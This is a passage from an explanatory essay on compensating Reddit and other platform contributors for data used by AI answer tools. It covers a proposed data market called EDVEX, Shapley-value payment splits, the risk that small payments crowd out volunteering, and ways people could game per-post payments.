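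The model has only two photographers, so each one matters, but Reddit has millions of contributors and would lose little if one left. It also keeps its rights to old posts after their authors leave. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such perpetual rights could weaken the platform's reason to protect creators' sales even without compensation.

The model is most useful as a warning about forums that need new posts. If Reddit paid experts enough to keep writing for its answer tool, it could let the tool draw away most of the experts' readers without losing the experts' knowledge. But those readers also correct mistakes, and the model leaves that out.

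### A market for posts

Jia and colleagues want people who create data to get more than whatever the platform offers. They propose the Equitable Data-Value Exchange, or EDVEX, a market in which AI developers would deal with groups of contributors. For a developer who wants better answers about boilers, it might work like this:

1. Software tests samples from many sources on small AI models and estimates which combination would help most.
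2. The people behind those sources form a temporary data union and offer their material as a bundle.
3. Developers bid for the bundle, or promise the union a share of later revenue.
4. Records kept during training track how the developer used each source, and the union divides the money by contribution.

One way to divide the money is the Shapley value. Each source gets the average of what it adds across every order in which the sources could be combined. Suppose a post about a boiler is worth $6 to a developer alone, a correction to it is worth $2 alone, and the two together are worth $12. The post adds $6 if it comes first and $10 if it comes second, so its author gets the average, $8. The correction adds $2 if it comes first and $6 if it comes second, so its author gets $4.

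Calculating this exactly quickly becomes impractical. Thirty posts can be combined in more than a billion ways, and a developer would have to measure how well a model works with each combination. Approximations exist, but Jia and colleagues acknowledge that results from small models may not apply to large ones. Developers may also refuse to say how they filter their data, and many models now learn partly from text that other models wrote, which makes the original source even harder to trace.

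Retrieval makes tracing easier because the system can record which posts it used for each answer. Measuring how much each post mattered is still hard. For example, a short reply that prevents a carbon monoxide leak may be worth more than the long comment it corrects.

Contributors whose posts are easy to replace could also undercut each other until the price is close to zero. Jia and colleagues hope that unions would prevent this by setting minimum terms, but they concede that undercutting remains a risk for very common data. EDVEX has never had a trial, so nobody knows whether it would cost more to run than it would pay out.

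Payments to Reddit users would be small. If Reddit shared half of its non-advertising revenue, or $83 million a year, equally across its 27 billion posts and comments, someone who had written 1,000 of them would receive about $3 a year.

Such a small payment could be worse than none. In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those who received nothing extra got about 28 right, those who received a few cents for each correct answer got about 23, and those who received ten times as much per answer got almost 35. Taking an intelligence test is very different from helping a stranger with a boiler, but a person who enjoys being generous may well lose interest when a platform values her help at a third of a cent.

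Reddit could instead use the money to pay nurses, heating engineers and other experts to check AI answers. At $100 an hour, $83 million would buy 830,000 hours of their work. Contributors would receive no cash, but readers would probably get safer advice than if Reddit gave each contributor a few dollars.

### Whether payment makes answers safer

Payment could improve safety by keeping experts who would otherwise leave. Jia and colleagues also argue that people who sell their data for a single fee lose any financial reason to maintain its quality or watch for misuse. A continuing share would give them that reason. The argument is plausible for a photographer who earns hundreds of dollars a year, but not for someone who earns $3.

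Paying for every post would attract junk. A third of a cent per post is too little to motivate a heating engineer, but far more than the cost of generating a short comment with AI, which may be around a hundredth of a cent. At that cost, someone could produce 10 million comments for $1,000 and collect about $30,000.

Paying users for each use would reward whatever kind of comment the answer tool selects most often. Reddit Answers tends to pick early comments with many votes and usually skips replies, so the man who joked about hitting his boiler with a hammer might earn more than the engineer who corrected him. A company that planted a recommendation for its sealant would be paid for it, in addition to getting free advertising.

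The Shapley value doesn't prevent this kind of cheating either. Suppose two people write equally good explanations, and either one alone is worth $6 to a developer. Each receives $3. If one of them posts a copy from a second account, the exchange divides the $6 among three posts, so she receives $4 and the honest contributor receives $2. Jia and colleagues list such gaming as an unsolved problem.

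A platform could instead pay for corrections once an expert has confirmed them. But people could then post mistakes from one account and correct them from another. Paying only for corrections to posts written before the scheme began would prevent that, at least for the existing archive.

Payment can also weaken a contributor's power to demand safety. Without pay for her data, the weaker photographer breaks even. If the AI's misuse of people in her photographs cost her even $10 in lost clients, she would leave unless the platform stopped it or helped her earn more. With pay, she is $712 better off staying, so the platform could ignore up to that much harm to her without losing her data.

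Paying contributors does even less for people who appear in their posts. If a woman earned money each time an AI answer used her complaint about a plumber, she would have a reason to keep it online even after learning it was false. If the plumber objected, the platform could hold back her payments while it investigated. This would give him some influence even if he had no account on the platform, but dishonest businesses could use the same rule to punish people for true complaints.
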